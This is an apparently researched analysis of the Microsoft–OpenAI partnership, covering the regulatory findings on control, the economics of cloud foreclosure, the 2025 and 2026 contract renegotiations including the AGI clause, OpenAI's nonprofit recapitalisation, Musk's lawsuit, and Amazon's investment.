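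Some of the evidence pointed to influence close to control. Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to affect OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing had limited its ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. That company seems to have built its product on OpenAI's API anyway, so any objection Microsoft may have made had a limited effect.

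OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 it changed its account and described Microsoft's potential leverage over five critical inputs, which the CMA blacked out in the published decision. OpenAI was planning a reorganisation by then and had reason to want Microsoft's rights reduced, so it had an interest in both accounts.

Other evidence showed that OpenAI could act against Microsoft's interests. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors in October 2024, made a deal with Apple, and launched a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's customers.

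The CMA also read the companies' messages from the week of Altman's dismissal, which are better evidence than their public statements. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the board. Its views on the new directors reached the board only through Altman and were not decisive. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the letter threatening to resign. Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, but it never used the right, and the 2023 agreement no longer included it.

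The timing of the decision helped Microsoft, which had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity six weeks earlier, in January 2025. The CMA cited this change as an important reason for finding no control, but did not say what it would have decided under the old terms. OpenAI's need for more computing is enough to explain the contract change, but the case shows that partners can reduce the level of control an authority finds by changing their terms while it is still investigating.

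The CMA said its decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns. It did find jurisdiction in a related case, Microsoft's 2024 hiring of most of Inflection's staff, and cleared that deal after examining its effect on competition.

### The European Commission's decision

The Commission began examining Microsoft and OpenAI under its merger rules around the same time. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in a speech on 28 June 2024 that officials had concluded the rules did not apply because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI (republished by IEU Monitoring, 2024).

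Vestager said she generally considered such investments good for competition because they gave small developers what they needed to build AI. She also warned that partnerships must not become "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other". The Commission was asking Microsoft and OpenAI for more information to find out whether their exclusivity clauses hurt competitors. Because it was acting under the EU's antitrust rules, which cover harmful agreements and abuses of a dominant position, it did not need to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

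| Partnership | Authority and date | Level of influence found | Why no merger review followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | CMA, May 2024 | Not material | Too little influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | No lasting control | Too little influence under EU law |
| Amazon–Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Undecided | UK sales and market share too small |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Not material | Too little influence |
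| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Material since 2019, but not control | No recent change in control |

### When a provider gains by serving a lab's rivals worse

If the CMA had gone on to assess Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, one of its main concerns would have been *foreclosure*, which is when a company refuses its rivals something they need, or supplies it on worse terms, so that their customers switch. The CMA worried that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from competing cloud providers and software companies at a time when many customers considered those models the best available.

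A stake in a lab can create a similar incentive in the market for computing. Suppose a provider owns 20 percent of lab A and also rents chips to A's competitor, lab B. The provider turns down an order from B for $500 million of computing, which would have earned it $150 million in profit. B can no longer serve all its customers, and those who switch to A spend $600 million there. To serve them, A buys another $200 million of computing from the provider, which earns $60 million in profit on the sale. After all its costs, A has $240 million of extra profit, and the provider's share of that is $48 million.

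By turning B away, the provider gives up $150 million to gain $108 million, so it does better by serving B. Turning B away would be more profitable if the provider owned more than 37.5 percent of A (90 ÷ 240), because its share of A's $240 million in extra profit would then exceed its $90 million net loss on computing.

| Provider's profit, in $ millions | Computing for lab B | Share of lab A's extra profit | Extra computing for lab A | Result |
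|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 20 percent of A | −150 | +48 | +60 | −42 |
| Owns 49 percent of A | −150 | +118 | +60 | +28 |
| Owns 20 percent, but B finds another cloud at once | −150 | 0 | 0 | −150 |
| Owns 20 percent, and others rent everything B was refused | 0 | +48 | 0 | +48 |

The provider's incentive to turn B away disappears if B can easily buy elsewhere, because the provider then loses a customer and A gains nothing. It also disappears if B's customers would switch to a third lab instead of A, or if a profit cap limits what the provider can collect from A. A long contract that fixes B's capacity and delivery dates makes turning B away expensive.

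A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, other customers, including A, rent all the capacity that B wanted. Refusing B then costs the provider nothing, so even a small stake in A makes refusal worthwhile. A shortage also makes foreclosure hard to prove, because a provider that delivers B's chips late can truthfully say that it has too few.

Under the January 2023 terms, Microsoft was due 75 percent of OpenAI's early profits, far above the threshold in the example. But OpenAI was making losses, so any gain from hurting its rivals would have reached Microsoft years later, if at all. Amazon has a much weaker incentive to hurt Anthropic's rivals, because its contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent.

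Google's position is different because it owns Gemini outright. If it served Anthropic badly and customers switched to Gemini, Google would keep all the profit from them. Its shares in Anthropic partly offset this incentive to serve Anthropic badly, so the proposal to make Google sell them could have removed one of Anthropic's protections while Anthropic was still renting Google's chips.

Keeping a lab's models off other clouds helps a cloud provider only if customers would switch clouds to get them. In January 2025, the CMA's separate inquiry into the cloud market provisionally found that access to AI models was not yet a strong reason for choosing a cloud. For example, Amazon's customers could use Claude without moving to Azure for OpenAI's models. This weakens the case that Microsoft's exclusivity had already shut out its cloud rivals, though models may matter more to customers as they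 build more of their software on AI.

### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

US authorities came closest to breaking up a partnership in a case about Google's search business. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search text advertising. That November the Justice Department proposed remedies that would have barred Google from owning any interest in rival AI products that answer users' questions, which would have forced it to sell its stake in Anthropic.

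Anthropic objected in February 2025. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it argued that a forced sale would depress its market value, make it harder to develop new products, and strengthen its much larger rivals. Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping its investor, but a large block of shares sold under a court deadline would probably have fetched a low price, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

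The government dropped the demand in March 2025. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites evidence that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department was still concerned that Google might use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of its investments in them instead.

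Judge Amit Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, reported that he refused to require Google to give notice of certain acquisitions, apparently including the AI deals the department had in mind, because it was not enough that such deals might prove harmful in future. Google kept its stake, but the case did not establish that the stake was harmless. The court had ruled on Google's conduct in search, and the department had changed only the remedy it sought.

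### Investigations of Microsoft and the cloud market

By late 2026 the authorities had largely shifted their attention from who controlled the labs to how the cloud companies behaved. The FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024, as Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported, and continued it after Andrew Ferguson became chair. Most of the questions the FTC sent to companies were about how Microsoft licenses its software, particularly for use with cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025).

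The FTC's inquiry also covered the OpenAI partnership. Holmes reported in *Microsoft's AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that FTC officials were asking Microsoft's rivals about its exclusive right to run OpenAI's models and its share of the lab's revenue. The FTC was still collecting evidence in February 2026 and had recently sent at least six of Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information about licensing and other practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April 2026, so the FTC has less to change in the OpenAI contract, but it can still examine past conduct and how Microsoft sells Copilot.

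A newer British law lets the CMA regulate a company without showing that it controls another company, has merged with one or has broken the law. The CMA can give a company *strategic market status* if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and can then set rules for its conduct. In July 2025, the CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the CMA consider using this power against Amazon and Microsoft.

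In 2026 the CMA was investigating Microsoft's business software under this law. By June it had received responses from organisations as small as a parish council (Adshead, 2026, *The £1,100 lock-in*). In October it expressed concern that Microsoft made it too difficult for customers to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). Microsoft could still receive the designation (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance*). Rules for business software could affect how Microsoft distributes AI through its products, but they would not directly change a lab's contract for computing.

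The EU's Digital Markets Act similarly imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run important digital platforms. Vestager said in 2024 that the act covered AI built into services already subject to it, such as search engines and operating systems. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether the act should also cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and aimed to finish in about a year. A designation would apply to the cloud services whether or not their owners held shares in a lab.

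### The consumer lawsuit against Microsoft

ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California in October 2025. They alleged that its exclusive contract had restricted OpenAI's access to computing power, raising the price of ChatGPT and lowering its quality. The subscribers accused Microsoft of holding back its own partner, which also competed with Microsoft's Copilot, whereas in ordinary foreclosure a supplier hurts its partner's rivals.

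The CMA's finding that Microsoft's control of computing had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models partly supports the first part of this claim. The effect on prices is harder to show. Chips were scarce everywhere, so OpenAI might have run short of computing even with several suppliers, and Microsoft stood to receive a large part of any profit OpenAI made. In addition, the subscribers bought ChatGPT from OpenAI, not Microsoft, and US federal antitrust law generally allows only direct buyers to recover damages. The end of exclusivity in April 2026 doesn't settle the dispute, because the subscribers' claim is about what they had already paid.

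## The 2025 renegotiation of OpenAI's terms with Microsoft

In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. They were negotiating over the rest of their exclusive contract when ChatGPT subscribers sued over it in October. On 28 October, the companies signed an agreement that converted Microsoft's capped claim on profits into ordinary shares and let an outside panel decide whether OpenAI had built AGI.

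### What each side wanted

OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft was supplying. Sam Altman had complained several times about the shortage, according to heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*. While Microsoft was the only permitted supplier, OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build. Microsoft also had a reason to loosen the arrangement. Data centres built for one lab are a bad investment if the lab later shrinks, but refusing to build them would have held back a company whose profits Microsoft shared.

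On 21 January 2025, a right of first refusal replaced Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure. The licence, the revenue share and Azure's exclusive right to the API continued to 2030.

OpenAI also needed to become a more conventional company to raise money. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It could lose up to $10 billion of funding if it did not finish by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* (Ford and Ghaffary, 2025) reported that the conversion needed Microsoft's consent and that Microsoft was the biggest holdout among the investors.

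The deadline gave Microsoft leverage, but Microsoft also stood to lose from waiting. Its licence ran only to 2030, and its claim on profits would pay nothing until OpenAI made a profit. OpenAI would also have bought less from Azure if it were short of money. In September 2025 the companies signed a nonbinding memorandum that let Microsoft convert its investments into shares.

### The $100 billion definition of AGI

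The two companies also had to settle what would happen if OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by comparison with human work, which was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars, so they had added a financial test in 2023. The test became public in December 2024 through documents OpenAI had given investors.

Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The news site The Information, quoted by Willison, put those profits at about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the system also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, so a very profitable but narrow product would not have counted as AGI.

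The word "ability" might have let OpenAI's board rely on a forecast of what a new model would earn, rather than wait for OpenAI to earn the money. The reported wording also doesn't make clear whether the $100 billion was OpenAI's own profit or the amount its investors would receive. Under the leaked 2023 terms, Microsoft would not have collected its original maximum of $92 billion until OpenAI had earned about $179 billion. If the test followed Microsoft's cap, which rose by 20 percent a year, the threshold for AGI would also have risen every January.

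The test protected Microsoft well until 2030. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so if the test required actual profits, OpenAI could hardly have passed it before the contract ended. By the time it passed, it would have been able to pay Microsoft everything it owed. Microsoft's lack of rights to models built after 2030 was a bigger problem, because both companies thought the technology might be most valuable then.

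The Decoder also cites a source who claimed that Microsoft already had access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The companies' own announcement of October 2025 is better evidence, and it says the licence "now includes" models built after AGI. Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting on Satya Nadella's testimony, also dates those rights to the 2025 restructuring.

### The agreement of 28 October 2025

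| Subject | Earlier terms | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial claim | Share of profits up to a cap | About 27 percent of the shares, with no cap |
| Computing | Right of first refusal on new capacity | No such right, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion from Azure |
| Models and products | Licence to 2030, without AGI | Licence to 2032, including AGI |
| Research methods | Covered by the same contract | Rights end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI |
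| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure | Only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers |
| Revenue share | 20 percent | 20 percent until the panel verifies AGI, over a longer payment period |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel of experts verifies it |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed, with limits if it uses OpenAI's technology |

Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent if OpenAI had not recently sold shares to other investors. By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, including $750 million in late 2024, so its shares were worth almost ten times what it had paid.

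OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services on top of its existing commitments, and in return Microsoft gave up its first claim on OpenAI's new orders for computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, relays figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, in which close to half of the company's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. At that rate, about $17 billion a year, OpenAI would need almost 15 years to spend $250 billion. The companies did not publish a schedule, but they evidently expected OpenAI to buy computing much faster than that.

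Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Anurag Rana thought the longer licence was "the most important aspect" of the deal, according to Ford and Ghaffary. Microsoft was building its own models but still used OpenAI's or Anthropic's in Copilot. The licence to 2032 covers a model's architecture, its weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft can therefore keep running and adapting OpenAI's models after it loses the right to the confidential methods OpenAI used to make them.

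The companies also classed models meant only for research or internal use as research methods. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep some of its best models to itself. Once its research rights end, Microsoft can use models that OpenAI releases, but apparently not those that OpenAI uses only internally, for example to design later models.

The new terms freed Microsoft to develop AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has declared AGI, the resulting models are subject to a compute threshold. The companies did not publish the threshold or explain what happens when a model reaches it, but it presumably limits how much computing Microsoft may use to train such a model. Without a limit, Microsoft could use OpenAI's methods and outspend OpenAI on training. The threshold was far above what the leading models of 2025 had needed, so it mainly restricted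 models Microsoft might train later.

Several smaller terms gave OpenAI more freedom. It could develop products with other companies, but any offered through an API had to run on Azure. It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's licence no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

### The agreement in the four outcomes

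If OpenAI failed, Microsoft's new shares would be worth as little as its old claim on profits. But Microsoft could sell the shares while other investors still wanted them, whereas the old claim would have paid nothing until OpenAI made a profit. Microsoft would also need other customers for more data centres if it had built them to serve OpenAI's $250 billion order.

The old terms were better for Microsoft if OpenAI did only moderately well, because they gave Microsoft 75 percent of profits and then 49 percent. The table compares those terms with a 27 percent stake, assuming OpenAI pays out all its profits and issues no more shares. It uses the leaked percentages from 2023 and leaves out the revenue share and Azure.

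| OpenAI's lifetime profit | Old terms, cap fixed at $92 billion | Old terms, cap after four annual increases | 27 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $19 billion | $19 billion | $8 billion |
| $179 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion | $48 billion |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | $191 billion | $135 billion |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $191 billion | $270 billion |

Microsoft does better under the new terms once OpenAI's lifetime profit passes about $340 billion, assuming a fixed cap, or about $710 billion if the whole cap had risen by 20 percent four times. Microsoft accepted a smaller share of more ordinary profits in exchange for an unlimited gain if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Investors were already pricing OpenAI's shares as though very large profits were likely, which made the exchange attractive. Microsoft's share price rose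 as much as 4.2 percent on the day of the announcement.

The agreement's biggest change was to what Microsoft would receive if OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the original clause, Microsoft would have had no licence to AGI and only a capped share of the profits from it. Under the new terms, it would keep its shares and could use the models until 2032, but it would lose its revenue share, its rights to research methods, and the exclusivity of its licence. Those losses would hurt Microsoft far less than losing access to the technology.

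### Who gained from an early declaration

OpenAI still had money to gain from declaring AGI early. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, so a 20 percent revenue share cost it about $2.6 billion a year. Ending those payments would save it twice as much if its revenue doubled. An early declaration would also let it sell its API through other clouds and keep its research methods from Microsoft before 2030.

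Microsoft had the opposite interest, though its stake in OpenAI slightly reduced the conflict. If OpenAI stopped paying $2.6 billion a year and its shareholders were better off by the same amount, Microsoft would recover about $0.7 billion of that through its 27 percent stake, but would still lose $1.9 billion for every year that the declaration came early.

Paying over a longer period may have made an early declaration even more attractive. Suppose OpenAI owed $2.6 billion for a year but had paid only $1 billion when the panel verified AGI. If verification cancelled the remaining $1.6 billion, OpenAI would gain by delaying its payments and declaring AGI before they came due. The companies did not disclose whether verification would cancel existing debts. A carefully written contract would still require OpenAI to pay these debts, and Microsoft's lawyers had good reason to insist on that.

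### Whether the panel removed the conflict

After October 2025, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would not affect the revenue share until a panel of outside experts had verified it. This addressed the most obvious potential abuse, that the board would declare AGI mainly to escape OpenAI's obligations. The new licence probably did more to reduce the conflict, because the most valuable right in the contract no longer depended on whether a system counted as AGI.

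Several billion dollars a year still depended on whether an expert panel agreed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies did not disclose who would choose the experts, who would pay them, or how long they could take. If each company appointed some of the members, the old dispute might continue inside the panel. Only OpenAI could start the process, and Microsoft would benefit from every month of delay.

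The expert panel would also need a definition of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it. If it still included the $100 billion test, the panel would have to judge both a machine's abilities and a business forecast, which AI experts would have no special qualification to assess.

Choosing a date for something gradual is also hard. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap and instead saw it as one step in a gradual improvement. The Decoder found it ironic that the companies then tied so much money to a single declaration, since Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" and Nadella had dismissed claims of reaching it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". A contract needs a date on which payments stop, and a calendar date would have left much less to argue about. The companies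 chose one when they dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The October agreement was part of a recapitalisation, in which OpenAI replaced its investors' capped claims with shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. But it lost its right to all the profits above the investors' caps.

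In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the conversion, calls the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with no control of the business and a stake reported to be worth about $30 billion. The campaign thought the public would lose under the final terms unless the nonprofit's new stake and warrant were together worth as much as its old rights.

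Under OpenAI's old structure, the amount the nonprofit would receive depended on how much OpenAI earned. Musk's expert witness estimated that investors, employees and the nonprofit had first claim on about $275 billion. OpenAI's witness put the figure "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would receive only about $6 billion of that first $275 billion, but every dollar after it.

| OpenAI's lifetime profit | Nonprofit under the old structure | Nonprofit with 26 percent |
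|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | about $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any shares from the warrant |

The calculation leaves out the annual increases in the caps and the claims of later investors, both of which would raise the break-even point. OpenAI never published enough detail to calculate that point precisely. Even so, the nonprofit is clearly better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company and worse off if AGI produces enormous profits, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for.

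OpenAI replied that the foundation's stake and warrant left it "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. Microsoft held slightly more on the day of the deal, so this would be true only if the warrant paid out or Microsoft's stake shrank. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, argued more convincingly that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A charity can sell shares and spend the money now, for example on making society more resilient to AI, whereas profits above a cap might never have come. The foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience but set no timetable. California Insider reported that Taylor later testified that the new structure could attract a wider range of investors and so made the mission less risky.

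Nadella made a similar case in court, saying the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". The foundation was wealthy by then, but under cross-examination he said he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, and of no grants it had made or research it had produced, according to GeekWire.

The campaign also feared that the warrant would make the nonprofit favour speed over caution, because by the campaign's account OpenAI must achieve the tenfold rise within 15 years. Ford and Ghaffary describe a rise of more than tenfold "after 15 years". If the price counts only at the end of that period, the foundation gains nothing from reaching the target early, and a pause of a year or two would hurt its chances less. Under either reading, the people responsible for stopping a dangerous release would have a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

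### The conditions set by Delaware and California

OpenAI could not safely complete the recapitalisation if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, or California, where it operates, objected. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. Pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, led OpenAI to abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Both decided not to object to the revised plan after obtaining written commitments, 20 by Not For Private Gain's count.

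The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main governance terms. The foundation alone appoints the new company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee, could attend the company's board meetings but not serve on its board.

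On safety, these duties go beyond an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, but they don't cover every decision that affects the public. Not For Private Gain regretted that they don't cover lobbying, for example. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's governance rights, and that both reserved the right to go to court.

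However, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company. The two states required only that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors not sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Its directors had tried to in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but employees and investors resisted, and the decision did not last. A safety committee that halted a release could face the same resistance, although it could now appeal to two attorneys general.

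Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow the stakes announced in October, the shareholders other than the foundation hold 74 percent, or 47 percent without Microsoft, so they could remove a director against the foundation's wishes only with Microsoft's support. Microsoft could not remove a director alone, but a director considering a costly safety decision would know that Microsoft's vote mattered.

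The conditions also apply to OpenAI and the companies it controls, which do not include Microsoft. If the committee halted a model that Microsoft already had, that decision would not by itself stop Microsoft from using it. The October agreement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models built after AGI, which might cover this case, but the companies did not publish them. The India tests of GPT-4 in 2022 had shown that a review process could fail once a partner held a copy of the model.

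Not For Private Gain called the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss". Under the old terms, if OpenAI had built AGI, the board could in principle have decided not to sell it. The safety committee can still block a release it considers dangerous, but it has no clear power to withhold a safe system on the grounds that selling it would concentrate too much wealth or power in a few hands.

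### Musk's lawsuit and the evidence against Microsoft

Elon Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had sued in August 2024, arguing that he gave OpenAI about $38 million on the understanding that it would remain an open-source nonprofit. He sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the nonprofit, according to DW. He also asked the court to return OpenAI to nonprofit status and to remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their jobs.

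Microsoft faced three claims in the first phase of Musk's case. The first was that Microsoft had interfered with Musk's contract with OpenAI, but Musk abandoned the basis for it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the second, that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because Musk had no relationship with Microsoft resembling a contract. In her order of 15 January 2026, she let Musk go to trial on the third claim, that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI's leaders in breaching their duties to donors. For that claim, Musk had to prove that Microsoft had known about the breach.

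Some of the evidence for that came from Microsoft executives. In March 2018, after Altman described plans for a commercial venture, Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives include the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI, and record that Nadella wanted to think through Musk's view of "closed openai".

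The evidence against OpenAI's founders was more damaging. In November 2017, after they had assured Musk that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". These notes show that Brockman doubted the assurances at the time, but they date from before Microsoft invested in OpenAI.

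Microsoft argued that it had known of no promise to Musk. OpenAI had stated in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else, and no witness testified that anyone had told Microsoft of a duty to Musk. Nadella said Musk had never contacted him to object to the partnership, although they had each other's phone numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Microsoft's lawyer told the jury in his closing argument that the quarrel between Musk and Altman had little to do with Microsoft. Scott's email strongly suggests that someone at Microsoft saw a problem, but a suspicion that donors might feel betrayed doesn't show that the company knew of a legal duty to them.

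The trial also showed that, besides the 20 employees it could place inside OpenAI, Microsoft had a right in future to place one for every ten people OpenAI employed. Quartz (2026) reported testimony that Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship. That figure must cover an earlier period or leave out some payments, since OpenAI's accounts show that it paid Microsoft more than that in 2025 alone.

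On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late on both remaining claims against OpenAI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the limit as three years. Musk argued that he had discovered the truth only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. But OpenAI had sent him the proposed terms of its for-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 he had publicly written that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

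The jurors therefore never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge accepted their advisory verdict. The claim against Microsoft failed as a matter of law because the claims against OpenAI had failed, according to *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long* (2026). The outcome removed an immediate threat to Microsoft's shares but did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

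The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal. His antitrust claims were left for a possible second phase. Swift (2026) thought the trial had made them harder to prove, because witnesses had spent three weeks describing fierce competition between AI companies. The judge remarked that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

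## The end of exclusivity and of the AGI clause, November 2025 to April 2026

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing on 28 October 2025, and less than a week later OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and to sell OpenAI's technology to its own customers. Microsoft thought the sales might breach its remaining exclusive rights. The companies settled the matter on 27 April with a new agreement that ended the exclusivity and dropped the AGI clause.

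### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI had started making deals with cloud providers other than Microsoft before the October agreement. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that in summer 2025 OpenAI arranged to run some of its services on Google's cloud. That September, OpenAI said its agreement with Oracle, a business software company that also rents out data centres, was worth more than $300 billion over five years. It had also signed contracts with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out Nvidia's chips. Microsoft still held its right of first refusal at the time, so it had presumably turned these orders down or approved them.

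| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to buy | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | More than $300 billion | About five years |
| Microsoft | $250 billion, on top of earlier commitments | Not published |
| Amazon | $38 billion in November 2025, another $100 billion in February 2026 | Seven years for the first contract, eight for the addition |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Several years |
| Google | Not published | Not published |

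The published amounts add up to about $710 billion, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion. Each supplier accounts for less than half of the total, so OpenAI is much less exposed to pressure from one provider than it was in November 2023. In exchange, it has taken on far larger fixed obligations.

In the February contract, OpenAI also promised to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, roughly the output of two large nuclear power plants. That use will start to grow in 2027, according to Amazon (2026). Any software that OpenAI adapts to those chips will be expensive to move to another cloud.

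### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon and OpenAI had been talking for years. GeekWire found in the filings that they signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that they were discussing an investment of about $10 billion in December 2025. One expert in the article thought people still saw ChatGPT as "the Kleenex of AI", a brand name that people use for the whole type of product.

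By 27 February Amazon's planned investment had grown to $50 billion. Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised another $30 billion each in the same funding round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Amazon's full investment would buy about 6 percent of the company. Much of the money could return to Amazon. If OpenAI spends the additional $100 billion with Amazon evenly over eight years, Amazon's investment will cover the first four years.

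Amazon had to pay $15 billion on 31 March. The contract for the remaining $35 billion, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), let it buy more shares at any time, at a fixed price that works out to about $688 each. It had to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The companies redacted the definition of that event in the published copy, and Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the event only as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones".

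Amazon's promise to invest in OpenAI would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their joint collaboration agreement, under which Amazon sells services that use OpenAI's models. Amazon also would not have to pay if OpenAI was bankrupt or had agreed to sell itself.

Two days before the deal, while the companies were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the $35 billion would depend on a public offering or an AGI milestone. The final contract includes the public offering condition, but the definition of the milestone is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it was AGI.

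Sam Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause like Microsoft's. The remark rules out a term that ends Amazon's rights at AGI, but the deal could still require Amazon to pay when AGI is reached.

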